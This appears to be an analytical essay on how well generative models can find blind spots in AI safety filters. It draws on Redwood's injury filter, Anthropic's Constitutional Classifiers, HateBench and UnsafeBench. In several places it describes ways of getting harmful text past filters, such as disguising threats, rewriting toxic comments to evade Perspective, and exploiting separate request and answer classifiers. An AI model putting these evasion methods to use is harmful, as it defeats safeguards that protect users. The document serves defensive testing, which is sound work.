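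*On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs* (2018) gives part of the explanation. GAN training may behave like minimising KL(p‖t), where p is the generator's distribution and t is the distribution of real images. KL(p‖t) heavily penalises images that look unreal but only mildly penalises leaving out real ones. Suppose that 1% of church photographs contain a person. If a generator reproduces the other 99% perfectly and never draws a person, its KL(p‖t) is ln(1/0.99), or about 0.01. Its KL(t‖p) is infinite, because it gives some real photographs a probability of zero. Language models start by learning to predict real text, which amounts to minimising KL(t‖p), so this stage of their training strongly discourages leaving out any kind of text entirely.

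### Inputs too rare for any budget

If a generator produces some kind of text once in a billion draws, a tester needs about three billion draws for a 95% chance of seeing it. A company with a small generator and many machines might manage that. Labelling the texts that pass the filter would be harder. At the 0.645% pass rate from the earlier example, people would have to read about 19 million texts. At ten seconds each, that would take 54,000 hours, or roughly 27 years of full-time work for one person.

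The chance of finding a weakness by sampling depends on the total probability of all the texts that would reveal it, so a low probability for one particular text means very little. Even an ordinary message of 50 tokens, each with a 30% chance of coming next, has a probability of only about 7 in 10²⁷. A tester who never draws one wording of a horoscope threat may well draw another that exposes the same weakness.

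The training data influences these totals. *Redwood Research's current project* (2021), by Buck Shlegeris, then Redwood's chief technology officer, describes the injury filter while the team was still building it. Fewer than 1% of random fan-fiction excerpts were at all likely to continue with an injury, because most fiction isn't about fights. The team therefore kept the same generator but gave it openings that seemed likely to lead to violence.

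### A shared idea of harm

Shlegeris published several examples of injuries that the filter wrongly passed. In one snippet, a friend shouts a warning to somebody running with a baby, and the next sentence is "I dropped my baby as I ran." In another, priests aim deadly spells at a character called Fil, and the story continues: "A few did. And they were successful."

Shlegeris suspected that the filter didn't understand what the priests had succeeded in doing, so he had other models continue the story to see whether they did. A small version of GPT-3 and Redwood's own generator continued it as though nothing bad had happened to Fil, while the largest GPT-3 got it right. Redwood decided not to count a miss as a failure if the generator didn't understand the injury either. This exception made some sense because Redwood's long-term concern was AI systems that do harm knowingly, but Shlegeris was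 unsure about it. He also saw no obvious rule for how many of the continuations had to show that somebody was hurt. A company that filters text for the public can't make this exception, because its readers will understand injuries that the generator doesn't.

A generator can write harmful text without understanding the harm, because it imitates people who did understand it. A blind spot shared by the generator and the filter becomes an obstacle when a tester uses the generator's own idea of harm to guide sampling. Commenters under the post discussed this problem.

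A commenter suggested looking for a "violence" latent, a feature inside the generator that represents violence. The tester could hold it constant and vary everything else in even steps to produce violent texts that differ in subject and style. Random sampling would take exponentially longer to reach some of these texts. The tester could also convert known violent texts into latent codes and sample around them. The commenter argued that even a crude latent would be a much better starting point than random sampling, which has rapidly diminishing returns. Violence is so common in fiction and news that a generator without any usable concept of it would probably be too weak for researchers to learn much from.

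Shlegeris replied that the filter's task was to recognise injuries, not violence, and that training the filter was probably already a way of finding such a latent. He expected the texts that activated it to be easy cases. The difficult misses would be injuries that don't activate the model's idea of injury, and he thought the dropped baby was one of them. He suggested that the model might have something like 20 different concepts of violence, and that training had to find each one.

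A hypothetical example shows how much the generator's training data can matter. A generator writes a million sentences at random, then another million while steered towards what it classifies as injuries. The filter passes 0.1% of sentences describing injuries that the generator recognises, 60% of those describing injuries it doesn't recognise, and 75% of harmless sentences. People read every sentence that passes.

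| | Random sampling | Steered sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised injuries | 20,000 | 900,000 |
| Unrecognised injuries | 100 | 10 |
| Harmless sentences | 979,900 | 99,990 |
| Recognised injuries missed | 20 | 900 |
| Unrecognised injuries missed | 60 | 6 |
| Sentences to read | 735,000 | 75,900 |
| Readings per miss of any kind | 9,200 | 84 |
| Readings per unrecognised miss | about 12,000 | about 12,000 |

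Steering cuts the reading needed to find misses in general by a factor of about a hundred, which supports the commenter. But it doesn't distinguish injuries the generator fails to recognise from harmless sentences, so it makes both rarer by the same factor. Finding the misses that Shlegeris cared about therefore takes as much reading as before.

The commenter could reasonably reply that many unrecognised injuries occur in violent scenes, as Fil's does, so steering the whole scene towards violence would make those injuries more common too. It would increase cases like the dropped baby much less, because that scene isn't violent.

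Redwood's later results fit both views. The two sentences the final filter missed in the random sample only faintly hinted at injury, as Shlegeris would have predicted. But the filter also passed the sentence about the man whose eyes exploded, which any usable concept of injury should cover. The generator and the filter were different models, so they could have different blind spots.

Sampling near the threshold doesn't reliably reach these cases either. Shlegeris describes a filter that accepts a sentence only if it rates the sentence at least 99% likely to be safe. If the ratings are accurate, sentences rated 99.1% safe should contain nine times as many injuries as sentences rated 99.9% safe, so people should read the 99.1% group first. But the ratings are inaccurate in a blind spot, as when the filter rated the exploding eyes 99.9% likely to be harmless.

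### Tuning that narrows the output

Fine-tuning may make a generator less likely to produce kinds of text it learned earlier. Redwood caused this by accident when it fine-tuned GPT-Neo on the first part of a fan-fiction collection sorted by file path. That part consisted almost entirely of stories about the teenage spy Alex Rider. When a man in a story asked the narrator's name, the fine-tuned model answered "Alex" about 70% of the time. It also inserted a reference to Alex Rider into a battle with fantasy monsters. The model could still produce other names, but a tester would have seen far fewer of them.

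Companies tune chat models much more heavily, often with rewards and the penalty KL(q′‖p) for moving away from the original model. This penalty measures divergence in the same direction as the one that lets GANs drop objects, so dropping a kind of text that makes up 1% of the original model's output adds only about 0.01 to the penalty. In the ideal solution from the earlier section, no text's probability falls to zero. But at b = 20, a text whose reward is 1 lower than that of the others becomes about 485 million times less likely relative to them. A kind of harmful text that the original model wrote once in 1,000 draws would then appear about once in 485 billion.

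Most evidence about how narrow current models' outputs have become comes from harmless writing tasks. Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, found that language models repeat themselves on open-ended prompts and that different models give similar answers. In their best-known example, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors involving time. The researchers described the answers as forming two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

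*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. A language model recorded what each of the 750 answers compared time to. Some answers contained several metaphors, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Time compared to | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| A river | 80.5% |
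| A sculptor | 18.4% |
| A pickpocket | 16.4% |
| A weaver | 13.6% |
| Fire | 6.0% |
| Nine other things, each in 7 to 31 answers | 0.9% to 4.1% each |
| 23 further things, each in fewer than 7 answers | 6.0% together |

The answers consist of one dominant metaphor and a long tail of others, not two clusters. This matters to a tester because the kinds of text in the tail are only rare, and a better prompt may produce them. Much of the tail came from answers that listed several metaphors. Of the 37 comparisons, 26 never appeared in an answer that gave a single metaphor, and 85.1% of the 617 single-metaphor answers used the river. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied. A tester who wants unusual threats might therefore do better to ask for a list of different threats than to ask for one threat many times.

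The size of the problem is still uncertain. Jiang and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, which have little in common. Schaeffer and colleagues looked at pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same prompt. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs exceeded a similarity of 0.8, the threshold Jiang and colleagues used for convergence. Pairs in the Jiang study exceeded it two to three times as often, so the answers were still more alike than Schaeffer's comparison would predict. Neither study measured how often people would choose the river cliché, and a generator trained on human writing may have learned it from them.

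It is also unclear whether tuning is responsible. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) finds the same effect across languages and describes its causes as unclear. The differences between languages tracked how well a model handled each language, as measured by a translation test, far more closely than the language's grammar or how many tokens it needs. A tester who has checked the variety of a model's English threats should therefore check again before using the model in another language.

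Refusals are easier to recognise. Anthropic generates training data for its filters with a "helpful-only" model, trained to be helpful but not to avoid harm (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Constitutional Classifiers*). A second model then removes any remaining refusals. Testers outside the large companies rarely have access to such a generator and usually need a modified open-weight model, like the one CHILLGuard's developers used.

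### Combining familiar features

A generator's training data limits the elements it can use much more than the ways it can combine them, so it can produce inputs that appear nowhere in that data. A language model trained on horoscopes and threats can write a threatening horoscope. An image generator trained on images of castles and cloudy skies can add clouds to a castle that it has only drawn in sunshine.

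Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2021), in *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether such combinations reveal faults that small pixel changes can't. They planted eight faults in image classifiers by training them further on a few hundred misleading photographs each. In one set, they labelled every building "palace" if the sky was clear and "castle" if it was cloudy.

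The researchers then used BigGAN, a GAN trained on ImageNet, to generate a palace that the faulty classifier labelled correctly. They made small changes to the numbers inside the first six of the generator's 18 layers, which control features such as position and shape. They used the classifier's gradient to choose the changes and stopped when the classifier labelled the image "castle". If the sky had visibly clouded over by then, the test had revealed the fault. They generated 200 tests per classifier, half in each direction, taking an average of 0.8 minutes per test.

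| Planted rule | Tests that revealed it, starting from the first class | Starting from the second class |
|---|---|---|
| Alp if the colours are strong, volcano if they are weak | 94% | 88% |
| Palace if the sky is clear, castle if it is cloudy | 67% | 73% |
| Wolf on snow, husky on grass | 68% | 36% |
| Orange with leaves, lemon without | 69% | 11% |
| Screen if switched on, monitor if switched off | 48% | 32% |
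| German shepherd with tongue in, golden retriever with tongue out | 25% | 34% |
| Screwdriver if it slopes down, ballpoint pen if it slopes up | 21% | 9% |
| Coffee mug with handle on the right, cup with handle on the left | 15% | 16% |

A test that changes every pixel only imperceptibly can't turn a clear sky cloudy, so it would never reveal these faults. Even the low percentages are useful, because a developer who sees the sky change in ten tests will probably work out what is wrong. However, the researchers judged the images themselves and knew which fault they were looking for. Generated castles may also have cloudier skies than generated palaces anyway, so it would have helped to compare these percentages with those for a classifier without the fault.

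The results for oranges and lemons show a limit on the generator's ability to combine features. Among tests that started from an orange, 69% removed the leaves, but only 11% of those that started from a lemon added them. Dunn and colleagues think this is probably because BigGAN seldom draws lemons surrounded by leaves. It could evidently draw both lemons and leaves, since it drew leaves around oranges, but the combination was hard to reach.

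The researchers also looked for new faults in ordinary classifiers. To check whether pixel tests would have found the same faults, they used two classifiers that others had trained to resist pixel changes. If both kinds of test exposed the same faults, that training should have helped equally with both.

| Tests originally made for | Correct on pixel tests | Correct on BigGAN tests |
|---|---|---|
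| EfficientNet-B4 | 56% and 53% | 27% and 24% |
| ResNet-50 | 36% and 32% | 25% and 22% |

In an earlier study by the same group, people judged that only about 80% of such generated tests had kept their label. If that holds here, and the resistant classifiers were marked wrong on every test that lost its label, their accuracy on the valid BigGAN tests would be about 34% and 30% in the first row and 31% and 28% in the second. The first gap would still be large but the second would nearly disappear, so the evidence of different faults rests mainly on EfficientNet-B4.

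Dunn and colleagues acknowledge that GANs leave out parts of their training data, but reply that a generator only has to cover enough to expose some faults. This is a good defence of using the method to find faults, but not of concluding that a classifier is sound when the method finds none.

Another way around the limit is to use a generator that has learned from more data than the filter, as the planted faults illustrate. The faulty classifier's extra training included no images of castles under a clear sky labelled as castles, but BigGAN had learned from all of ImageNet. The same can happen with text, as when the largest GPT-3 model correctly interpreted what had happened to Fil and the smaller models didn't. The advantage is smaller than it looks if the filter is itself a tuned language model, because most of what it has learned comes from the same kind of general text that the generator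 learned from. More data also doesn't help if later tuning keeps the generator from using it.

### Writing the rare kind into the condition

A tester who knows what kind of text to look for can prompt the generator for it, even if it would rarely appear otherwise. Suppose that one in 1,000 of a generator's texts is a horoscope, one in 1,000 is a threat, and the two are independent. Threatening horoscopes then make up one text in a million. If the generator complies with a prompt for threatening horoscopes, nearly every text will be one, so the prompt raises the probability almost a millionfold. A similar rise would turn a kind of text that appears once in a billion draws into one that appears once in 1,000, and a tester would need about 3,000 draws instead of three billion to be very likely to see it.

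How much more often errors occur depends on the condition added. In the experiments by Wiles and colleagues, placing the crayfish in a net made ResNet-50 about 3,700 times as likely to classify the image as a chainlink fence, while giving the Persian cat a green background made misclassification as a snow leopard only about 15 times as likely. The researchers had to collect failures before they could find these descriptions, so the descriptions could not have reduced the work of collecting those failures.

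A condition can also work around a shared blind spot. "A parent trips and drops a baby" is a clear instruction even to a generator that doesn't count this as an injury, because the tester has supplied the part of the concept that the generator lacks. In Shlegeris's terms, the tester can write prompts for the 20 concepts of violence one at a time instead of finding a single latent that covers them all.

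The prompts that testers write now limit which failures they find. The generator could already write a threatening horoscope, but the filter's weakness stays hidden until someone thinks to ask for one. Drawing more samples from the old prompts would be a very slow way to find it.

Testers can also ask a language model for unusual ways to disguise a threat. Suppose the model suggests a horoscope once in 10,000 suggestions, and half the texts written from that suggestion are suitable. If the tester writes one text per suggestion, a threatening horoscope turns up once in 20,000 texts, so the tester needs 60,000 texts for a 95% chance of seeing one, far fewer than three billion. But a model that compares time to a river in four answers out of five will probably repeat a few disguises too, and the tester may get the same suggestions thousands of times.

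### Filters trained on generated text

Some filters are trained on the same kind of generated text that testers use. The best-documented example is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. Their "constitution" is a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, for example, it permits explanations of school chemistry but forbids content about acquiring restricted chemicals.

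Sharma and colleagues had the helpful-only model write requests for each kind of content on the list, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Other programs translated these texts, paraphrased them, or applied known tricks for getting past filters, sometimes several at once. A language model also read descriptions of known attacks and wrote new attacks, some spread over several messages. To reduce false alarms, the researchers added harmless texts from outside contractors.

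If a tester drew new texts from this generator under the same conditions, the filter would look better than it is, because training lowers its errors on that distribution. The new texts differ from the training texts in wording, but they come from the same list of kinds, in similar proportions and in the same style.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the generator can write the kinds of harmful text that make up 95% of real cases, and that the filter misses 0.2% of these and 30% of the rest.

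| | Miss rate in the generator's test | Miss rate on real harmful texts |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 0.2% | 0.95 × 0.2% + 0.05 × 30% = 1.69% |
| After further training with the same generator | 0.1% | 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 30% = 1.60% |

The test measures a failure rate of 0.2%, which is about an eighth of the filter's real rate. Sampling more texts from the generator would only narrow the confidence interval around 0.2%. The test also exaggerates progress, because the measured failure rate halves while the real rate falls by about a twentieth.

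Labels can add a second error. Training texts often take their labels from the category the generator was given, so any text generated for a forbidden category is labelled harmful. If the generator produces rude complaints when given the category "veiled threat", the filter learns to block rude complaints. A test labelled the same way will then count every blocked complaint as a correct decision. Human labellers would catch this mistake, but they can't add the kinds of text that the generator never produced.

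The filter may also learn to recognise the generator. If every harmful example came from a model and every harmless one from a person, machine-like phrasing would predict harm, and the filter would catch generated threats more easily than real ones. This signal is much weaker when the same model also writes harmless answers, as it does in Anthropic's approach.

Switching to another company's generator should help, but probably less than one might expect, because models from different companies can share common answers. The river answer, for example, dominated a pool of answers from three companies' models. Schaeffer and colleagues did not test whether the models also share rare answers, which matter more to a tester.

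Anthropic has relied on people for much of its testing. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 participants to attack an early version of the filters, with rewards of up to $15,000. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more, no participant got answers to all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail of an unfiltered model's answers. That version also refused many harmless requests. A later version refused far fewer and still stopped over 95% of attacks kept out of its training, compared with 14% for the chatbot without filters.

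Cunningham and colleagues report 13 serious weaknesses from 695,000 further attempts to attack filters of this generation. Four of the weaknesses led to answers to every target question, with at least half the detail an unfiltered model gives. The attacks succeeded partly because one filter judged the request and another judged the answer, and some answers are recognisably harmful only when read with the request. Generated answers would not have exposed this weakness if labellers had read them alone, because the labellers would also have called them harmless. The successor judges the request and answer together. Its developers still train it on synthetic data, but they evaluated its components on about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers whose attacks had never entered the training data. Excluding whole people, instead of single messages, prevents an attacker's favourite trick from appearing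 in both the training and test data.

That evaluation also shows that filters trained on similar data don't have to share every blind spot. Cunningham and colleagues compared two separate language-model filters with a probe, a simple classifier that reads the chatbot's internal numbers while it writes. The two filters' rankings of the attacks were more similar to each other than the probe's were to the better filter's. Combining the probe with that filter stopped more attacks than combining the two filters. A tester could look for misses where the probe and the filter disagree. But as Redwood's researchers argued, anything that finds a filter's mistakes can also become part of the filter, and Anthropic has done this with the probe. For exchanges that the probe flags, the final score gives the probe 55% of the weight and the filter 45%, so a tester of the whole system needs something else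 to compare it with.

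## Measuring and widening what the generator covers

A tester can't tell what a generator leaves out from its output alone, so finding the gaps requires outside evidence. The tester can hide a known kind of harm and see whether sampling finds it, compare the filter failures the generator finds with those from another source, or retrain the filter on the generator's samples and test it on failures found by other means.

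### Hiding a kind of harm

Lal, Lahoti and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Adversarial Discovery for Safety Classifiers*, used forum comments that crowd workers had labelled for five kinds of toxicity. For each kind, they started with 25 toxic comments that did not belong to it. A program then rewrote these comments to get them past Perspective, a free toxicity filter from Google. A rewrite counted as a full success if it got past Perspective and belonged to the kind excluded from the starting comments.

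The simplest method, WordNet, replaces words with synonyms. Polyjuice uses GPT-2 to negate, shorten or rearrange a comment. Discover-Adapt prompts PaLM 2, a Google language model, to name kinds of toxicity and then rewrite the comment to fit one of them.

| Hidden kind | WordNet | Polyjuice | Discover-Adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity attack | 0% | 2.8% | 5.0% |
| Sexually explicit | 0% | 0% | 3.5% |
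| Insult | 0% | 0% | 3.6% |
| Obscene | 2.0% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Threat | 0% | 5.4% | 2.6% |

Discover-Adapt's best result was 5%, and no method reached 6% on any kind of toxicity. Getting past Perspective was much easier than finding something new. Another method had PaLM 2 explain why a comment was toxic before disguising it. With identity attacks hidden, 57.2% of its rewrites got past Perspective, but none of these was an identity attack.

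A 5% yield is still useful to a tester. At that rate, 59 texts give a 95% chance of at least one full success, and even at 1.2% about 250 are enough. But these hidden kinds were easy to find because they were missing only from the starting texts, and PaLM 2's training data surely included plenty of insults and threats. A kind of harm that is rare in the generator's training data, or that nobody has named yet, would be much harder to find.

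The true yields may also be lower. PaLM 2 decided whether each rewrite belonged to the hidden kind, and on balanced samples it was right only 76% to 86% of the time. It classified 10% to 34% of the WordNet rewrites as the hidden kind, although synonyms rarely turn an insult into a threat. Either the starting comments already contained some of the hidden kind or PaLM 2 was often wrong. The success count also relied on the assumption that every rewrite was still toxic, but negating a comment can make it harmless.

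Later researchers have left topics out of the filter's training data instead. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) describes a filter trained without four randomly chosen risk topics. It did about as well on three of them as it did after full training, but its accuracy on copyright violations fell to 62.2%. Leaving a topic out of the training data therefore doesn't always make a filter worse at handling it, and developers can use this test to find the topics where it does.

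Other papers score the search itself. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) counts how many of six threat categories a search triggers, and measures how far each attack is from known ones. The distance can reveal threats outside the six categories, which the count misses, but it is also high for text that is merely odd.

A tester can run a similar check with failures that people have already found. Suppose the tester withholds ten known kinds of failure from the generator. If sampling turns up six of them, the generator covers roughly 60% of such failures, although with only ten kinds the 95% confidence interval runs from 26% to 88%.

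### Estimating what two sources both missed

The same reasoning gives an estimate of how many failures remain. Suppose generator A exposes 40 kinds of failure and generator B exposes 30, with 20 kinds on both lists. B found half of A's kinds. If B is equally likely to find a kind whether or not A found it, B finds about half of all kinds, so there are about 60. The two lists together contain 50, which leaves about ten. In general,

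N ≈ n_A · n_B / m,

where n_A and n_B are the lengths of the lists and m is the number of kinds on both. Ecologists estimate fish populations this way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

The assumption of independence usually fails for generators, because failures that are hard for one to find tend to be hard for the other. In an invented example with 100 kinds of failure, each generator finds 80% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones.

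| | Kinds | Found by A | Found by B | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50 | 40 | 40 | 32 |
| Hard | 50 | 5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| All | 100 | 45 | 45 | 32.5 |

The formula gives 45 · 45 / 32.5, or about 62 kinds. The generators found 57.5 between them, so the tester would conclude that about five remain, when the true number is 42.5. More generally, if p_A and p_B are the average chances that each generator finds a kind, the formula returns about

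N · p_A · p_B / (p_A · p_B + cov),

where cov is the covariance between the two chances across all kinds. Shared blind spots make cov positive and the estimate too low. Kinds that neither generator can write are the extreme case, since they add nothing to either list. If the two sources have opposite strengths, cov is negative and the estimate is too high.

A tester with only one source can estimate coverage by counting the kinds of miss that appear just once. The Good–Turing formula estimates coverage as 1 − f₁/n, where n is the sample size and f₁ is the number of kinds seen once. If 12 kinds appear just once among 200 misses, the next miss has about a 6% chance of being a new kind. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) applies the formula to language models' answers. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) adapts the idea to estimate how often a deployed system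 will meet situations that its data barely covers.

The result depends on how finely the tester divides failures into kinds. If every wording counts as its own kind, the estimated coverage is zero. The formula also accounts only for failures that the same source would eventually produce.

Repeated runs of one model have the same limitation. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) ran language models twice each to look for security flaws in software. Of the confirmed flaws found in either run, between 35% and 83% were found in both, depending on the model. If both runs found equally many flaws, the overlap formula implies that together they found between 77% and 99% of the flaws the model can find. This estimate leaves out flaws that the model can't recognise, because both runs miss them.

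### Comparing generators with people

People are a better second source than another run because they are less likely to miss the same inputs as the generator. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) compares automated and manual attacks on the same set of challenges. Automated attacks succeeded more often on most of them, especially those that needed systematic exploration, while people sometimes did better on those that needed a creative idea. If that also holds for safety filters, the two lists will overlap less than independent ones would, and the formula may overestimate what remains.

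Comparisons of success rates can mislead. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) points out that open competitions attract many inexperienced attackers, who lower the human average, and that automated methods often make orders of magnitude more attempts. Comparing lists of distinct failures avoids part of this problem, because unskilled attackers who find no failures don't shorten the list.

Human attackers also leave gaps in coverage. According to *STAR* (2024), people given open-ended instructions may focus on familiar or easily exploited weaknesses, and their attacks often reflect their own experiences.

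New human-written inputs can still expose many filter failures. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that filters caught 54% to 91% of 1,300 prompts from public collections, but 3% to 50% of 145 new ones, many of them disguised as professional requests. Developers may have trained the filters on the public prompts, which would help explain the gap. The new prompts may also have been harder, since the researchers wrote them to be subtle and included some boundary cases.

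### Comparing generated inputs with real ones

*HateBench* (2025) tests hate speech filters on text from six language models. *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) repeats the test and compares the results with those for human-written comments. The table gives F1 scores for three of the filters.

| Who wrote the text | Perspective | OpenAI's moderation filter | TweetHate |
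|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Vicuna | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| GPT-4 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| OPT | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| People | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.66 |

A tester who used only GPT-3.5 would have concluded that OpenAI's filter was excellent. Part of the spread in F1 comes from the mix of texts, because F1 falls when a smaller share of them is hateful. A filter that catches 90% of hateful texts and wrongly flags 15% of the others would score 0.92 on the GPT-3.5 texts and 0.78 on those from OPT. The real gap is larger, and style may explain some of the rest. *HateBench* found profanity in 53% of GPT-4's harmless texts and 17% of GPT-3.5's. The human-written comments came from a separate collection with its own labels, so a different definition of hate could also have lowered the scores on them.

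Image filters can do better or worse on generated images than on real ones, depending partly on their training. For *UnsafeBench*, Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) labelled about 10,000 images, roughly half from the web and half from a gallery of AI-made pictures. Two filters trained on real images had lower F1 scores for sexual content on AI-made images than on real ones. NSFW_Detector scored 0.68 compared with 0.78, and NudeNet 0.60 compared with 0.65. MultiHeaded, trained only on AI-made images, scored 0.82 on AI-made images and 0.69 on real ones.

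When Qu and colleagues grouped the filters' mistakes by content, they found many artistic renderings and grids of small pictures among the AI-made images. To test whether these features mattered, they took 17 real images that the filters had caught and restyled them as oil paintings or rearranged them into grids. The filters generally caught fewer as the style became stronger or the grid finer. A tester who samples from an image generator may therefore be measuring how well a filter handles artistic styles such as oil painting. Generated images were also harder to judge. The researchers set aside 29% of the AI-made candidates as neither safe nor unsafe, compared with 13% of the real ones.

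They also found 58 hateful images that both Q16, a small classifier, and GPT-4V, a large commercial model, had classified as safe. A tester who looked only for disagreements between the two would have missed all 58. Since then, developers have begun to build filters for both photographs and synthetic images, such as Google's *ShieldGemma 2* (2025).

A generator can also produce some unusual inputs too rarely and others too often. As with Persian cats, Wiles and colleagues found far more failures among ImageNet's real images of flies (8%) and crayfish (18%) than among Imagen's, which were more typical. Yet about 9% of Imagen's crayfish images contained a blue crayfish, while perhaps one in 10,000 real crayfish is blue.

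### Retraining the filter and testing it elsewhere

If generated failures resemble real ones, a filter retrained on them should also do better on failures from other sources. Hartvigsen and colleagues retrained two classifiers, HateBERT and one based on the language model RoBERTa, on their generated statements. They then measured how well each classifier ranked toxic texts above harmless ones (a score of 0.5 is chance).

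| Test set | HateBERT, before and after | RoBERTa, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| SocialBiasFrames, written by people | 0.60, 0.71 | 0.65, 0.70 |
| ImplicitHateCorpus, written by people | 0.60, 0.67 | 0.57, 0.66 |
| DynaHate, written by people | 0.47, 0.66 | 0.49, 0.54 |
| TOXIGEN, generated | 0.57, 0.96 | 0.57, 0.93 |

Training on the generated statements improved both classifiers on all three human-written sets, even though the labels came from the prompts and were often wrong. But the gains averaged 0.12 and 0.06 on human-written text, compared with 0.39 and 0.36 on generated text. A developer who tested only on generated text would have overstated the improvement on human-written text by a factor of three to six.

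Wiles and colleagues retrained an image classifier with batches that contained 5% generated failures. Its accuracy on generated failures kept out of training rose from 5.6% to 88.1%, while its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 82.6% to 82.1%. They had generated many images from each caption, so similar images may have been in both the training and test sets. They report no test of the retrained classifier on difficult real photographs, which would have shown whether it overcame its weaknesses or learned what Imagen's failures look like.

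Qu and colleagues trained classifiers on their mixture of real and AI-made images, then tested them on five other collections. A simple classifier on top of CLIP had the highest F1 on their own test set, 0.859, but averaged 0.752 on the other collections. A retrained vision-language model scored 0.844 on their test set and averaged 0.836 on the others. Choosing by the score on their own test set alone would have favored the classifier that did worse elsewhere.

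After its injury project, Redwood Research suspected that much of the apparent gain in robustness came from "telltale signs" of the contractors' attacks. The filter may have learned to give higher scores to text that looked like an attack, without getting better at recognising injuries. That would explain why attacks took longer after retraining while the miss rate on random samples did not improve. But a follow-up check found that the filter had learned little about the attacks themselves. At a threshold of 0.5, it passed over 99% of the tool-assisted rewrites kept for validation, although most of the rewrites in the training set described injuries. The filter's actual threshold was so low, however, that a slight rise in the scores of attack-like text could still have made the contractors' work harder.

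Harmless texts in the same style can reveal this. Suppose a filter blocks 5% of harmless texts before retraining, whether people or the generator wrote them. If it blocks 20% of the generator's harmless texts after retraining but still 5% of the human ones, it has probably learned to recognise the generator. Another useful check is to test the filter on failures found by an attacker that wasn't used in training. *DACE* (2026), which describes a way to train chatbots against an attacker rewarded for variety, includes a test of this kind.

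### Ways to widen coverage

The simplest way to widen coverage is to add an unrelated generator. When Wiles and colleagues repeated their tests with DALL·E 2, the classifier labelled none of 30 flies as bees, but it mislabelled nine of 30 when the prompt put the fly on a flower, so the weakness was not specific to Imagen. Each new generator needs its own prompts and label checks, and a chatbot much like the first may add little. If 50 independent misses from the new generator include no new kind, the 95% upper bound on the share of its misses that are of a new kind is about 6%, and the tester may prefer to use the remaining labels elsewhere.

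A generator closely related to the model under test may also be useful. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022) recommends testing a chatbot with prompts from the same model, because the problems a model has are likely to overlap heavily with those it can find. If a filter is a tuned language model, a tester could generate inputs with the model it was built from, but should also use an unrelated model to cover blind spots that the filter and its base model share.

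Base models, which have not yet gone through chat training, are useful where chat models refuse. Becker and colleagues sent 1,836 requests to each model, half of them designed to draw out hateful text. GPT-4, GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS produced no hateful texts, while OPT, an old base model from Meta, produced 742. But base models' output is messier. In a sample of OPT's texts, the labels assigned by a language model differed from people's labels 36% of the time, compared with 12% across all models. Chat training doesn't always prevent hateful output either. Mistral-Instruct produced 1,253 hateful texts, more than any other model.

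A tester can also build conditions from a list of attributes, so that rare combinations get as many texts as common ones. Becker and colleagues used 34 identity groups and broke down the results by group. Most of the filters wrongly flagged many harmless statements about gay people. An average over all groups would have hidden this. The researchers attribute the problem to the thresholds they chose, because it did not appear with the original thresholds.

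Ten topics, eight styles and five relationships between sender and recipient make 400 combinations, or 8,000 texts at 20 each. A tester can cover every pair of attributes with 80 well-chosen combinations, or 1,600 texts, but may then miss a failure that needs three particular attributes together. Another option is to search all 400 combinations and keep only the most serious failure for each. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) applies this approach, called quality-diversity search, to several generations of Google's Gemma models. A combination with no failures needs a closer look, because either the filter is strong there or the generator can't write that kind of text.

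If the tester has no list, the generator can suggest one. Lal and colleagues compared ways of choosing which kind of toxicity to add when identity attacks were hidden. When PaLM 2 named kinds it identified in the starting comment, 13.4% of the rewrites were identity attacks. When it first listed 25 kinds common on forums and the program used five of them at random, the share was 26%. Using all 25 gave 19.8%, but with samples of 50 texts, the difference between using five and using 25 could be due to chance. The extra prompts cost very little, but the list includes only the kinds the model generates.

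The wording of the request also matters. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) had one automated attacker make 22,500 attacks on five chatbots, varying only its instructions. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions named a broad area of harm or one very specific harm than when they named something in between. They also succeeded more often when the instructions included examples, and less often when they included explicit definitions of harm. These success rates don't show which wording finds the widest range of failures, since examples could raise the rate by steering the attacker towards a few tricks that work.

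Real incidents can reveal kinds of harm that nobody thought to list. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes how the security company Sangfor updates its filter. A program scores how much each conversation differs from the filter's training data and keeps those that score above the 99th percentile of the training data's own scores. It groups these conversations into clusters, and analysts decide whether each cluster is a new kind of harm, a harmless change in what users talk about, or noise. The analysts found requests for help with gambling this way. A generator then produces many more examples of each confirmed kind of harm. The method needs access to users' conversations and a lot of analysts' time, because the program would keep about 10,000 of every million conversations even if ordinary traffic looked exactly like the training data. It also finds a new kind of harm only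 after it has appeared in users' conversations.

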